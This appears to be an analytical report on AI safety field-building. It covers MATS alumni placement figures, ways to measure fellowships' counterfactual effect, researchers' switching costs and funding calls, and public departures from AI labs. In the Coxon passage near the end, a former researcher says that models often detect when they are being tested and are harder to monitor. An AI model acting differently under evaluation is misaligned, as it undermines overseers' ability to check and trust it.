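The most detailed published analysis of MATS alumni dates from 2024. Richards reports that 46% of alumni from the first four programmes (72 people) answered a survey about their careers. The percentages imply that 35 of them (49%) were employed or interning in alignment or in control, the study of how to keep an untrustworthy AI system from doing damage. Another 21 (29%) were doing alignment research independently, one was working on AI capabilities (making systems more powerful), and the other 15 were doing something else.

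In total, 78% of the respondents were doing alignment research. The 46% response rate implies about 157 alumni, so the true share could have been anywhere from 36% to 90%, depending on what the non-respondents were doing. The lower end is unlikely, but alumni who had left the field had less reason to reply. The 78% also includes people without an employer, so the 49% is a better measure of whether fellows find jobs.

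The newer 80% claim covers more people, but MATS's 2026 guide for applicants doesn't include a definition of safety work or the number of alumni MATS traced. When recruiting for its ninth programme, MATS said more than 200 alumni worked at organisations including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the research institute RAND. The first three also build the most capable AI systems, so whether a job there counts as safety work depends on the team.

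MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 responses. An analysis of 106 of them, also unsigned, is hard to use because its figures are inconsistent. MATS puts the share at safety organisations at 50% to 80% or more in the summary, but the table by intake implies about 95% overall. The table also implies that about 81% worked at frontier labs, the companies that build the most advanced models, which is hard to believe given the other figures. About a third of the 106 came from the newest intakes and had had little time to leave the field. MATS warns in the analysis that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and treats the results as an upper bound.

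Little is known about alumni who left safety. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay collected 647 public profiles of people from nine fellowships, 218 of them from MATS. He estimated that about 30 worked at frontier companies outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety, and that the share who stayed in the field was similar to the share MATS reports. But he relied on AI tools and his own judgement, without a formal definition of safety work, and he could only find people who listed their fellowship on LinkedIn. People who left the field might well omit it. Seventy-two of the 647 had gone on to another fellowship, so some apparent placements may have been further training.

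Other programmes report similar rates. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) audits 17 programmes and is by an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of them. LASR Labs, which takes 12 to 16 people at a time, claims in recruitment posts that 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. The Talos Fellowship, which trains people for AI governance, gives a figure of 58 out of 83 alumni, or 70%, in a donation appeal. Neither had published a full report on its results. Only two of the 17 published the response rate for the survey behind their claims.

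### What a placement rate leaves out

Suppose that 80 of every 100 fellows end up working in safety. This 80% placement rate doesn't show how many of them would have done so without the fellowship. If 70 would have, the fellowship changed where ten people work. If only 20 would have, it changed where 60 people work.

There are good reasons to think that many fellows would have found jobs in the field without the fellowship. Applicants must already know about the field and want to try it. In the summer 2026 intake, MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* counts 569 people, about 26% of applicants, who had applied before and were still interested enough to try again. Thomas-Walters notes that 30% of surveyed MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. MATS then chooses the applicants it considers strongest, who are also most likely to impress an employer.

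When the winter 2023–24 fellows were asked what they might have done without MATS, 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 21% mentioned working for a technology company outside alignment. They could choose more than one answer. Some of the first group would presumably have stayed in the field, though perhaps with slower progress, while some of the second might never have entered it.

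Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, says the fellowship is mainly meant to accelerate researchers' development rather than convert people, because researchers take a long time to train and often need an apprenticeship with one of a few mentors. On this view, a fellow who would eventually have found a safety job still benefits if she gets it a year earlier or does better work in it. That is a reasonable aim, but a placement rate doesn't measure acceleration either.

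Fellows' own estimates are also difficult to interpret. In the 2024 survey, according to MATS, 10% said the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months and 14% said one to six months. For 78%, the publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. The combined figure does not show how many chose each answer, and somebody who thought there was a one in five chance of losing the paper could fairly answer "possibly". Like Arkose's callers, respondents also had to imagine what they would have done without help, which is difficult.

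In the 2025 survey, 32 alumni credited the programme with better research or technical skills, 30 with a stronger CV, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. Better skills can add to the research the field produces, but a stronger CV may only move one applicant ahead of another for the same job. It can also save an employer from assessing hundreds of applicants it doesn't know.

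### Comparing fellows with people who just missed a place

Researchers could estimate a fellowship's effect by comparing the lowest-ranked applicants it admitted with the highest-ranked applicants it rejected. Both groups wanted to work on safety, and their applications were about equally strong. If far more of the admitted group have safety jobs 18 months later, the fellowship probably caused the difference.

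Thomas-Walters proposes formalising this idea with a regression discontinuity design. An analyst plots each applicant's later outcome against their admission score and looks for a sudden jump at the cutoff. A slightly higher score should only slightly raise the chance of a safety job, so a jump would reflect the effect of the fellowship. The outcomes could come from LinkedIn and published papers instead of a survey. However, past applicants gave their details for admission decisions, so a programme would need their consent or another legal basis to use them in the study.

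At MATS, the numerical score only decides which applicants reach the mentors. According to MATS (2026), an overview of the same admissions analysis, mentors ranked almost nobody from the bottom tenths of those applicants. People just above the score cutoff therefore got hardly any more places than people just below it, and comparing them would show nothing about the fellowship. The 63 people on the waiting list make a better comparison group.

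One intake could provide useful evidence if the difference were large. If 80% of the 126 people with offers and 60% of the 63 on the waiting list were in safety jobs 18 months later, a simple comparison would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the figures were 80% and 70%, the chance would be about one in three, so MATS would need to combine several intakes. It would also have to allow for people on the waiting list who got a late place, reapplied, or joined another fellowship.

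People on the waiting list are an imperfect comparison group for fellows, because mentors ranked them lower. But selection is imprecise. In three earlier intakes, information from applications explained only 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. Mentors rated only the people admitted, so applications may be more predictive across the whole pool. Near the bottom of the list of offers, though, a modest difference in ranking is probably a weak predictor of who will have the better career.

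None of the 17 programmes Thomas-Walters audited had published such a comparison, or one with any other group. According to Kidd, the funder Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS in detail but has not made the results public. In *Impact Analyst* (2026), a job advertisement from September, MATS called its understanding of its own impact "still more qualitative than it should be". ML4Good, another training programme, said in response to the audit that it would aim to publish a comparison with rejected applicants for its next cohort.

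Kidd was doubtful about running a randomised trial among the best applicants. Mentors volunteer their time and choose their own fellows, and he thinks even a slightly worse selection could be harmful if AGI is only a few years away. Results would also take 6 to 18 months. These are serious objections to changing admissions, but they don't apply to looking up what happened to past applicants.

An ML4Good organiser raised a better objection to the near-miss comparison. Programmes may have most of their effect through a few exceptional participants, who are never near the cutoff, so the comparison would miss that effect. It would still show whether the next ten places are worth funding, which a programme needs to know when deciding whether to grow.

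### Applicants and openings

Even if a fellowship gets someone a job, the field doesn't necessarily gain a researcher. Thomas-Walters points out that this also depends on whether the employer would otherwise have found somebody equally good. If so, the fellowship changed who got the job but not how many people work on safety. None of the audited programmes had published evidence on this.

Applicants greatly outnumber places wherever figures exist. According to Kidd, MATS hires about 2% of applicants for operations roles. Another safety organisation received 670 applications for a single special-projects post. In *Should I Apply to a 3.5% Acceptance-Rate Fellowship?*, one fellowship estimates its acceptance rate at 3.5% and describes rates below 5% as very common. The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals moving into AI safety, had over 700 applications for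 its first cohort. Jacob writes in *Lateral Workshop applications* that the organisers turned away some top candidates because the workshop lacked room.

None of these figures is for a permanent research post, the kind of job a machine-learning researcher would most likely want. They also overstate the number of people per job, because one person can apply for many jobs. If 1,000 people each apply for 20 of 50 similar jobs, the average job gets 400 applications, but there are only 20 people per job. Some applications are written with AI and exaggerate the applicant's experience.

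Comparing the number of fellows with the size of the field avoids the problem of repeat applications. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026. Kidd estimates that the whole field has the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time staff. One year's graduates would therefore equal at least half the current field and might outnumber it. Some will return to university or do a second fellowship, but the field would still have to grow very quickly to employ most of the others.

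Employers nevertheless leave some posts open for months. Żurek attributes this to a lack of senior mentors, experienced managers, people who can build organisations, and grantmakers. Junior researchers can't fill those posts immediately, however many apply. Kidd also thinks the supply of founders, field-builders and grantmakers limits growth, and says that strong mentors seem much rarer than strong fellows.

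Established researchers are more valuable to the field than one might infer from the number of rejected applicants. A new PhD graduate who joins a safety team takes one of the available jobs, whereas a professor who starts supervising alignment projects can create places for several students. Arkose was trying to reach such established researchers with its emails and calls.

The shortage of openings is also part of the reason some researchers who intend to change jobs don't. In summer 2026, 2,077 people applied to MATS and received no offer, and Kidd says that many rejected applicants are very proficient researchers or engineers. But the shortage explains little about the 35 interviewees whom Gates counted as not interested in alignment work, and it doesn't necessarily stop researchers from adding a safety project in their current jobs.

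### Experienced professionals who tried to enter

Interviews published in 2026 describe how the shortage affects mid-career professionals. The project interviewed 18 of them, along with seven leaders of organisations and recruitment specialists. Thirteen of the professionals, with an average of 15 years' experience, called entering AI safety the most complicated career change they had made.

One senior professional went through eight hiring stages, including two work tests that took eight hours in total, over eight months for a job managing a small team. At least three interviewees had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Seven said continuing no longer felt sustainable. Three had obtained transition grants or paid fellowships, and five had started building their own projects instead of waiting for an employer.

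Nine candidates said they did not know which signs of ability counted with employers, and three organisations admitted difficulty judging experience from outside the field. One candidate with ten years in product development was told to build something to show initiative, but nobody could say what would count. One employer found that applicants with impressive operational careers did surprisingly badly in work trials, and another described applicants who could not discuss the experience listed on their CVs.

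Most of these people had spent hundreds of hours on applications, courses and other preparation, so they were willing to enter the field. But they were not typical of everyone who tries to. Most came forward after reading an earlier article by the same interviewers about problems in recruitment, which probably attracted people who had struggled. The published account also doesn't separate those who eventually found work from those still looking.

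It identifies none of the 18 interviewees as a machine-learning researcher. They came from technology, policy, law, consulting, government, healthcare, communications, operations and education. Someone with several papers on language models could probably show a safety team her skills more easily, and might have a much shorter search. The interviews are good evidence that some capable people want to move and can't, but they don't show how often this happens to the researchers in Gates's study or the conference surveys.

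### Selection by outlook

Several hiring-side interviewees also described questions that tested whether candidates belonged to the AI safety community: which events they had attended, which programmes they had completed, and whether they knew the vocabulary. Such questions relate to a broader criticism of field-building. In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues study AI safety as a community with its own ways of producing and judging knowledge. They trace its ideas partly to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good, and to the study of existential risks, or threats to humanity's survival.

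Ahmed and colleagues then examine how career advice, web forums, forecasts, research papers and prize competitions develop and spread those ideas. The criticism is that field-building selects and funds people with a particular outlook. A student may learn about the risk from a forum, get advice from an organisation that shares its assumptions, and win a place on a fellowship run by people who also hold them. If most people who disagree leave along the way, agreement among those who remain is poor evidence that the outlook is correct.

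MATS's admissions data support part of this. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that applicants in summer 2026 had to rank risks from AI and were scored from 0 to 100 on how closely their order matched a reference order. The stated purpose was to find out whether they were working on safety "for the right reasons". The overview of the admissions analysis calls this score a cheap, effective screen but warns against trusting it blindly. It also found that, of all the types of reference, those from AI safety organisations were most closely associated with success.

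A test like this could exclude useful people. Four of Gates's interviewees were interested in alignment work but did not accept the central argument for it. Someone like them might do excellent technical research and still score badly because they ranked surveillance or unemployment above loss of control.

Defenders of selective recruitment argue that a programme meant to reduce risks from advanced AI has a legitimate reason to prefer people who share that aim, particularly if its training would be equally useful for building more powerful systems. Kidd thinks that leaders and people who work independently benefit greatly from a shared sense of mission, but that many posts in finance, law or human resources don't require it. Defenders also argue that more and more MATS mentors care mainly about whether a fellow can carry out research, usually in machine learning, and less about knowledge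 of AI safety strategy.

The admissions figures partly support this last reply. The first screen removed fewer than 10% of applicants, while the later scoring removed about 60% of those who remained. The empirical track's scoring formula gave no marks for opinions about risk, so skill seems to have mattered more than outlook at that step. But mentors choose the research topics and the final fellows, so their assumptions can still affect who gets in. The multiplier for relevant experience also favours people who already work on similar questions.

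Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk avoided some of academia's problems by building their own intellectual community, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. For example, a student who could not persuade a sceptical department to supervise an alignment project might find a mentor at MATS, but a researcher who doubts the usual arguments might get a fairer hearing in an ordinary university group.

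MATS could test how much an applicant's outlook affects offers by comparing applicants with similar research and technical scores but different rankings of AI risks. If applicants whose rankings matched the reference order got many more offers, the fellowship would be selecting for agreement as well as ability. MATS could then follow both groups to see whether agreement predicted better research.

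## What it costs to change research direction, and what funding can do

Most MATS fellows are early in their careers and have little to give up. An established machine-learning researcher who moves into long-term safety has more to lose. Economists call this loss a switching cost.

A professor of computer vision with five doctoral students might consider moving to alignment. She knows which problems in her field are ready to solve and which have gone unsolved for ten years, but much of that knowledge is useless in alignment. Colleagues cite her and invite her to speak because of her vision papers. Her third-year students can't start again without delaying their degrees, and her collaborators, who chose her for her expertise in vision, may not want to follow her. She has promised a funder results on vision, so she can't spend the money on something else. If her usual conferences take few safety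 papers, she also has to learn what reviewers expect elsewhere.

A side project leaves nearly all of this in place. It requires some reading and perhaps means giving up a vision paper that the student on the project would otherwise have written. If the project fails, she can drop it. If she closed the vision programme instead, she would lose all of this at once, and after a few years away she could not easily return. She can therefore sensibly start a side project but refuse a full switch on the same evidence about AI risk. She would also learn from the side project whether she is good at the work before giving up anything larger.

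### The price of moving a scientist

In *The Elasticity of Science*, the economist Kyle Myers (2020) estimated how much money it takes to change what scientists study. He used data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but it also invites applications on narrow topics, such as brain tumours in children, and typically sets aside $2 million to $3 million for each.

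For each of these calls, Myers knew how much money was available, how closely each scientist's earlier papers resembled the call's objectives, and who applied. An algorithm measured the resemblance by counting shared topics, giving rare topics more weight. If scientists pass up calls with more money on unfamiliar topics and apply to calls with less on familiar ones, their choices show how much extra money would make up for a given difference in topic.

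The analysis covered about 20 million scientist-call pairs. On average, a scientist had about a 5.5 in 10,000 chance of applying to a given call. In a version of the model that allows for expected competition, Myers found that one standard deviation more similarity raised this chance by 17.5 in 10,000, compared with 4.1 in 10,000 for one standard deviation more money. Most of the effect of similarity came from scientists who were already very close to the topic. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

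Changing a scientist's research direction by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year, according to the abstract of an earlier version of Myers's paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The elasticity of science* (2018). That is a small change. In one of Myers's examples, a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A closely related next project would be a dengue vaccine in the same species, and an average one would be a vaccine against the monkey equivalent of HIV. The scientist would need about four times the funding to be as willing to take the average project as the dengue project.

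In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, written for a broader audience, Myers (2019) put the price of a 30% change in a scientist's work at roughly $4 million in expected funding. That is far more than any common type of NIH grant provides, although he often saw changes of this size in the data.

These prices may overstate the cost of moving itself. NIH staff told Myers that they use targeted calls to fill gaps in the agency's portfolio, which are often topics that scientists already like less. Some of the reluctance he measured may therefore be about the topic rather than its distance from their current work. His model also assumes that scientists see every call, so a virologist who never heard about a call on brain tumours would look unwilling to move.

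The estimates also concern the decision to apply, not the effect of winning a grant. To study that effect, Myers compared scientists whose proposals were of equal quality but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the objectives of the call. Both effects faded after four to five years, so the targeted grants apparently did not change the winners' research direction permanently.

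According to the published abstract, however, more productive scientists applied for the targeted grants, and their extra output may have more than covered the higher cost.

### What happens to the work

Money can pay for students and equipment, but a researcher also risks doing worse work in a subject she knows less well. In *The pivot penalty in research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how a paper's impact varies with its distance from the author's recent work. They used 37 million papers from 1970 to 2020, all by people with at least five publications.

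They compared the journals a paper cites with those the same author had cited over the previous three years. A pivot of 0 means the mix of journals is identical, and 1 means there is no overlap. They counted a paper as a hit if its citations put it in the top 5% for its field and year.

For papers published in 2010, the fitted chance of a hit falls from 9.1% at a pivot of 0 to 2.2% at a pivot of 1. Most moves are smaller. When authors publish in a field that is new to them, out of 22 broad fields, their average pivot rises from about 0.5 to 0.7. Hill and colleagues associate this with a drop of about two percentage points, or roughly 40%, in the chance of a hit.

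Part of that drop reflects who pivots. If weaker researchers change subject more often, their papers would have fewer citations anyway. Comparing papers by the same person removes this difference, and for 2010 it reduces the slope by about a third, from 7.8 to 5.3 percentage points. On that slope, a move from 0.5 to 0.7 lowers the chance of a hit by about one percentage point, which is half the headline figure but still a fifth of the average chance.

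Even within one person's career, a pivot may come at a bad time, for instance after she runs out of ideas. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at researchers who had cited a paper that was later retracted, which gave them a reason to move that was unrelated to their talent. After the retraction, those who had cited the paper several times pivoted further than similar researchers, by 0.037 on the 0-to-1 scale, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points relative to that group. This is better evidence that moving does harm, but it isn't conclusive, because a retraction also makes some of a researcher's existing knowledge worthless, which could lower the impact of her work even if she didn't move.

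The penalty appeared among newcomers and veterans, in large and small teams, and with or without a grant. Larger pivots tended to involve new co-authors, but working with them did not remove the penalty. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier version worried that the paper paid too little attention to the benefits of pivoting, and that the timing of rewards or changes in journals' preferences might explain some of the result (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025).

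The penalty doesn't show that changing subject is a mistake, for two more reasons. Citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, so a modestly cited alignment paper could do more to prevent harm than a famous vision paper. Each paper is also compared only with the researcher's work from the previous three years, so someone who settles in a new subject soon stops counting as a pivoter, and the penalty describes only their first papers after the move.

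### Does this apply to machine learning?

Myers's prices probably don't apply to machine learning. A single piece of biomedical laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, whereas a vision researcher who starts studying deception in language models can keep her graphics cards and much of her software. She can also keep many of her methods, because both subjects involve training neural networks and designing experiments on them. She can often publish at the same conferences, where Silva classed about 6% of the 2025 papers as safety papers.

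Machine-learning researchers are also less able than, say, virologists to count on their speciality existing in ten years, because large general models have overtaken many specialised systems in language and vision. A researcher whose topic is disappearing has to move anyway, so the disadvantages of moving to safety should be compared with those of moving to whatever else she would have chosen, and the difference may be small.

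Changing direction can still be hard. Myers attributes part of the cost of switching to preferences and habits of thought, which machine-learning researchers have too. A small university group may also lack the computing power to study the most capable models. Switching is harder when the new topic is further from the old one. Someone who attacks image classifiers can start attacking chatbots within weeks, while a specialist in medical imaging who wants to prove theorems about AI oversight has a great deal to learn.

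The pivot penalty is hard to apply to machine-learning researchers because the measure works badly in computer science. Publication databases treat each year's conference proceedings as a new journal, so an author can appear to pivot by citing this year's conference. Distributed computing and computer hardware were among the ten fields, out of 153, where larger pivots were not associated with lower impact, but Hill and colleagues note that the larger computer-science fields showed the usual penalty. Measuring pivots by field instead of journal avoids the problem with proceedings, but there are only 154 fields, so a move from vision to alignment might not register.

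Research on COVID-19 may be the closest parallel, since scientists from many subjects rushed to a new and urgent problem. In 2020, larger pivots went with lower expected impact in 89.5% of fields among papers on other topics, but in only 59.5% among COVID papers. Perhaps outsiders are at less of a disadvantage in a new subject because nobody has a long head start. But many fields had few COVID papers, and random error in small samples pushes a percentage like this towards 50%. When all COVID papers were pooled, larger pivots still went with lower expected impact.

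Changing direction is probably easier in machine learning than in biomedicine, especially between neighbouring topics, but a newcomer's first safety papers are unlikely to match her established work. This fits with what many of Gates's interviewees wanted, which was a project close to what they already did.

### A worked example

The following invented figures illustrate how the same grant can be generous for a side project but far too small for a full switch.

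Suppose a funder offers $400,000 for safety research. The vision professor thinks she has a 25% chance of winning, and the application would take time worth $10,000 to her. She values a dollar of research money at a dollar. A side project would cost her $150,000, mostly in her own time and a student's. A full switch would cost $1.4 million: $600,000 in existing grants she would have to give up, $500,000 for papers she would not write while learning, and $300,000 for retraining students and losing collaborators.

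In the first case, she finds the two subjects equally worthwhile. Winning the grant for a side project would leave her $250,000 better off. A 25% chance of that is worth $62,500, more than the application costs, so she applies. If the funder required a full switch, winning would leave her $1 million worse off, and she would not apply.

People rarely find two subjects equally worthwhile, however. Let B be the extra value she places on doing the safety work instead of her present work. It may be large if she is worried about AI, or negative if she finds alignment dull. Let G be the grant, C the switching cost, p her chance of winning and a the cost of applying. If she would not do the work unpaid, she applies when

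p × (G + B − C) > a,

which means that the grant has to be larger than C − B + a/p. If B is larger than C, she would do the work even without a grant.

| | Side project | Full switch |
|---|---|---|
| Switching cost (C) | $150,000 | $1,400,000 |
| Smallest grant worth applying for if B is zero | $190,000 | $1,440,000 |
| She does the work without any grant if B is above | $150,000 | $1,400,000 |
| She applies for the $400,000 grant if B is above | −$210,000 | $1,040,000 |

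The grant changes her decision only if B lies between the last two figures in a column. For the side project, that range includes people who don't care about safety and even people who would rather stay in vision. For the full switch, it includes only people who already value the change at more than $1 million, but not quite enough to switch without the grant. A researcher who values the switch at $1.5 million would take the money, but she would have switched without it.

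If the chance of winning falls from 25% to 3%, a side project's expected gain falls to $7,500, less than the cost of applying. The professor then stays in computer vision, though she would have accepted the grant if she had been offered it without applying. A popular call for proposals can therefore put off the established researchers it is meant to attract, because their time is valuable. A short first-stage application helps.

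Funders can also reduce the switching cost, C. In the example, cutting it by $100,000 is worth as much to the professor as adding $100,000 to the grant. A funder might pay for a term without teaching so that she can learn the subject, or for a postdoctoral researcher who already knows it. Myers was surprised that almost no money from major science funders went explicitly to helping scientists change direction. Grants nearly always pay for producing research, so scientists have to learn a new subject before they apply or while they do the promised work.

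Longer and more flexible grants also reduce the risk. *Why researchers change direction*, by Josie Coburn, draws on interviews with 21 biomedical researchers. Many of those who had changed direction could do so because their funding gave them some protected space. One interviewee compared some funders to trains, which only reach the planned destination, and others to jeeps, which can explore. Coburn recommends flexible grants, support for collaboration and more stable careers, so that worries about income don't outweigh the wish to try something new. The interviews cover researchers' explanations of changes they made, so they don't show how many more would move if funders took this advice.

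Larger studies of scientists are consistent with this. The literature review in *Off the beaten path* cites evidence that scientists with tenure are more likely to diversify their research, and that support from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute encourages biomedical scientists to explore new lines of work. People who win tenure or prestigious funding may already be more adventurous, but job security would plausibly make a failed project less frightening. Job security would also reduce the $500,000 the vision professor expects to lose in unwritten papers, because nobody would dismiss her for publishing little one year.

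### Offers of money for safety research

Three funders have made large open offers for technical safety research since 2023. OpenAI appealed most directly to newcomers, saying that applicants needed no previous experience in alignment. In December 2023 it announced Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million programme with support from former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. University laboratories, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for $100,000 to $2 million, and graduate students for a one-year fellowship worth $150,000. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the Superalignment team, which was less than a year old. A professor who had moved her whole group into alignment because of one company's interest would have had reason to worry about her next grant.

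In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research. It expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Applicants began with an expression of interest of no more than 300 words, so a first attempt took little work for someone unsure of their chances.

The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million, grants of up to £1 million, and access to computing power. Its research agenda described alignment problems for specialists in other subjects, such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science. This should make switching easier even for people who never win a grant, since a game theorist can start on a problem stated in terms she knows. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, and the institute had announced awards to 60 projects in eight countries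 and a second round for that summer.

OpenAI's maximum grant of $2 million would be only half of what a biomedical scientist needs to change her work by 30%, by Myers's estimate. If changing direction in machine learning costs a quarter as much, the largest of these grants could pay for a substantial change, while a $100,000 grant would suit a side project. None of the three calls required applicants to give up their other research, so side projects are more likely than substantial changes.

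The size of a fund and the number of awards don't show how many people it brought into the field. Sixty funded projects could come from 60 research groups new to safety or from 60 established safety groups. Even a count of first-time applicants would include people who had only redescribed their existing work as safety research. To judge how well a call for proposals recruited researchers, a funder would have to report how many applicants and grant holders had worked on long-term safety before, how much the new projects differed from their earlier papers, and how many kept working on safety after their grants ended.

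### Old work under a new name

Hobbhahn found that academics would often rather relabel their topic than change it, so researchers may also take safety money for work they would have done anyway. This need not be dishonest if the funder defines safety broadly enough to include topics such as robustness.

The worked example shows why funders should expect such applications. A researcher who plans no change has no switching cost. At a 3% chance of winning, a $400,000 grant has an expected value to her of $12,000, which is more than the $10,000 cost of applying. The vision professor with a genuine side project would not apply at those odds. As a call becomes more competitive, relabelled projects could therefore make up a larger share of applications, unless reviewers are good at rejecting them.

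Research on other sciences gives some indirect evidence. In Myers's data, applicants to targeted calls were overwhelmingly people already close to the topic. Hill and colleagues found that papers with large pivots were much less likely to acknowledge a grant. Relabelling existing work would produce both patterns, but so would sensible specialisation, because a funder usually gets better research on brain tumours from people who have studied them.

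The comparison of winners and losers is more informative. The winners' papers were closer to the call's objectives than the losers' papers were. That would not be expected if NIH grants had paid only for relabelled work, so the money seems to have changed what people studied. However, the algorithm compares the words and topics of documents, so a winner who borrows the funder's vocabulary will score as more similar even if her experiments are the same. Myers's result therefore makes pure relabelling less likely, but some relabelling may still have occurred.

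A funder has a good answer to part of the objection. Suppose a robustness group already studies how to stop attackers from manipulating language models. If a grant lets it hire two more people, the group can do more of this work, which is just as valuable whether or not anyone there calls it safety. The objection holds only if the group would have done the same amount of work without the grant, or if the work does little to prevent the harms the funder cares about.

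Funders can also ask for answers to particular questions, which makes it harder for researchers to present an old project as a new one. But this helps less when the question already belongs to an established field. Several of Open Philanthropy's 21 areas were in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. Many researchers had worked on that subject for years without any interest in long-term safety.

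A funder could test for relabelling in the same way as a fellowship, by comparing winners with applicants who narrowly missed out. Readers who did not know who had won would review each applicant's papers from the three years before and after the decision. They would judge only the experiments, because titles and introductions are the easiest parts to relabel. If the rejected applicants used other money to do much the same research as the winners, the grants had little effect beyond changing who paid for the work.

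## Public moves and public letters at AI companies, 2023-2026

Some researchers have changed career direction without a grant, and at least one gave up a stake in his employer to do so. Their reasons and what they did next are on public record because they were already famous or became famous by leaving.

### Hinton, Bengio and Leike

Geoffrey Hinton did some of the basic research on neural networks, the technique behind today's AI. He left Google in May 2023, aged 75, after ten years there. He told the *New York Times* that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on Google, and said publicly that the company had acted responsibly. He had once thought that machines more intelligent than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, but no longer did. He also told *MIT Technology Review* that he was leaving partly because he was getting too old for detailed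 technical work.

Since then, Hinton has mostly given talks and interviews. He left his employer and took up public advocacy but did not start a programme of safety research, so a count of new long-term safety researchers should exclude him.

Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal professor who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, changed his research. He explained himself in an August 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. It opens by correcting a BBC headline that had said he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he had never said.

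Bengio writes that for most of his career he did not think about the harmful uses of his results, because they seemed so far from human abilities and the work was only academic. He now calls this short-sighted, and thinks he also paid too little attention to the possibility of losing control of superhuman AI. He must have been at least partly aware of the debate, since he mentions in his *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks* that he had been interested in the topic for about a decade.

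He had expected human-level AI to take decades or centuries, but after ChatGPT changed his view, he put it at 5 to 20 years in the essay. According to TIME, he needed all winter and much of the spring to accept the implications, and he described how hard it is to realise that work you thought would benefit humanity "may actually be catastrophic".

A researcher who accepts that the risk is real may also have to accept that her own best papers contributed to it. The vision professor's budget in the worked example did not include this difficulty. It is presumably greater after thirty years of papers than after one, which might be part of the reason Hobbhahn found professors more dismissive than students.

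Still, a psychological explanation of why people avoid a conclusion doesn't show that the conclusion is right. Bengio offers his explanation as a reason for humility on all sides, since he and the colleagues who disagree with him are generally rational people with similar values. He also says in the FAQ that he would really like to be convinced there is no need to worry. If that is true, wishful thinking would have favoured his old view, which makes it slightly more likely that the evidence changed his mind. But he wrote all this afterwards, and people often reconstruct their own reasons inaccurately.

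Bengio writes that scientists should not make claims they can't support, but that as decision-makers they also have to take precautions under uncertainty. His argument bears on an objection in Gates's interviews, where interviewees wanted examples in current systems. Requiring such examples is right for a published claim but may be too strict for a precaution. Even so, a researcher can think precautions are justified and leave the work to somebody better placed.

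In June 2025, two and a half years after ChatGPT's release, Bengio launched LawZero, a nonprofit with about $30 million in donations. It aims to build an AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own, and that could check what other AI systems propose to do. If Bengio had received a form like Gates's five months after ChatGPT's release, he could have reported that he had changed his mind and signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but not that he had started a research organisation. Few researchers could have moved as easily, because he had a secure post and a name that attracts donors, which a PhD student with the same conclusions would have lacked.

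Yann LeCun, the third winner of the 2018 Turing Award, knows the same arguments and rejects them. He has called the idea that AI will take over the world ridiculous. He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate and that designers can build in limits. Many of Gates's interviewees said much the same, so inexperience alone can't explain their objections.

Jan Leike was already working on alignment, as co-lead of OpenAI's Superalignment team, when he resigned in May 2024. He said that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities, that his team had struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken second place to products. Later that month he joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research, so his move did not change the number of people working on alignment.

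### Leaving and staying at Anthropic

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 after three years of working on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic. Pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, is capabilities work, meaning it makes systems more powerful. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year partly because of Anthropic's reputation for safety.

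In his resignation post, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*, he accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He told Axios in an interview for *Scoop* (2026) that he quit because of the pressure to win and because models were becoming harder to monitor and often detected when they were being tested. He had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety, but he expected that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners later.

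Leaving Anthropic after four months cost Coxon his shares in the company, because none vested until staff had been there six months. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) reports that Anthropic was worth about $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market in November. Coxon still had OpenAI shares. At Stanford that month he called them "blood money" and seemed reluctant to part with them, but a few days later he promised their whole value to AI safety organisations. Giving up the Anthropic shares is better evidence of his sincerity than anything he posted, because it cost him money whether or not anyone noticed.

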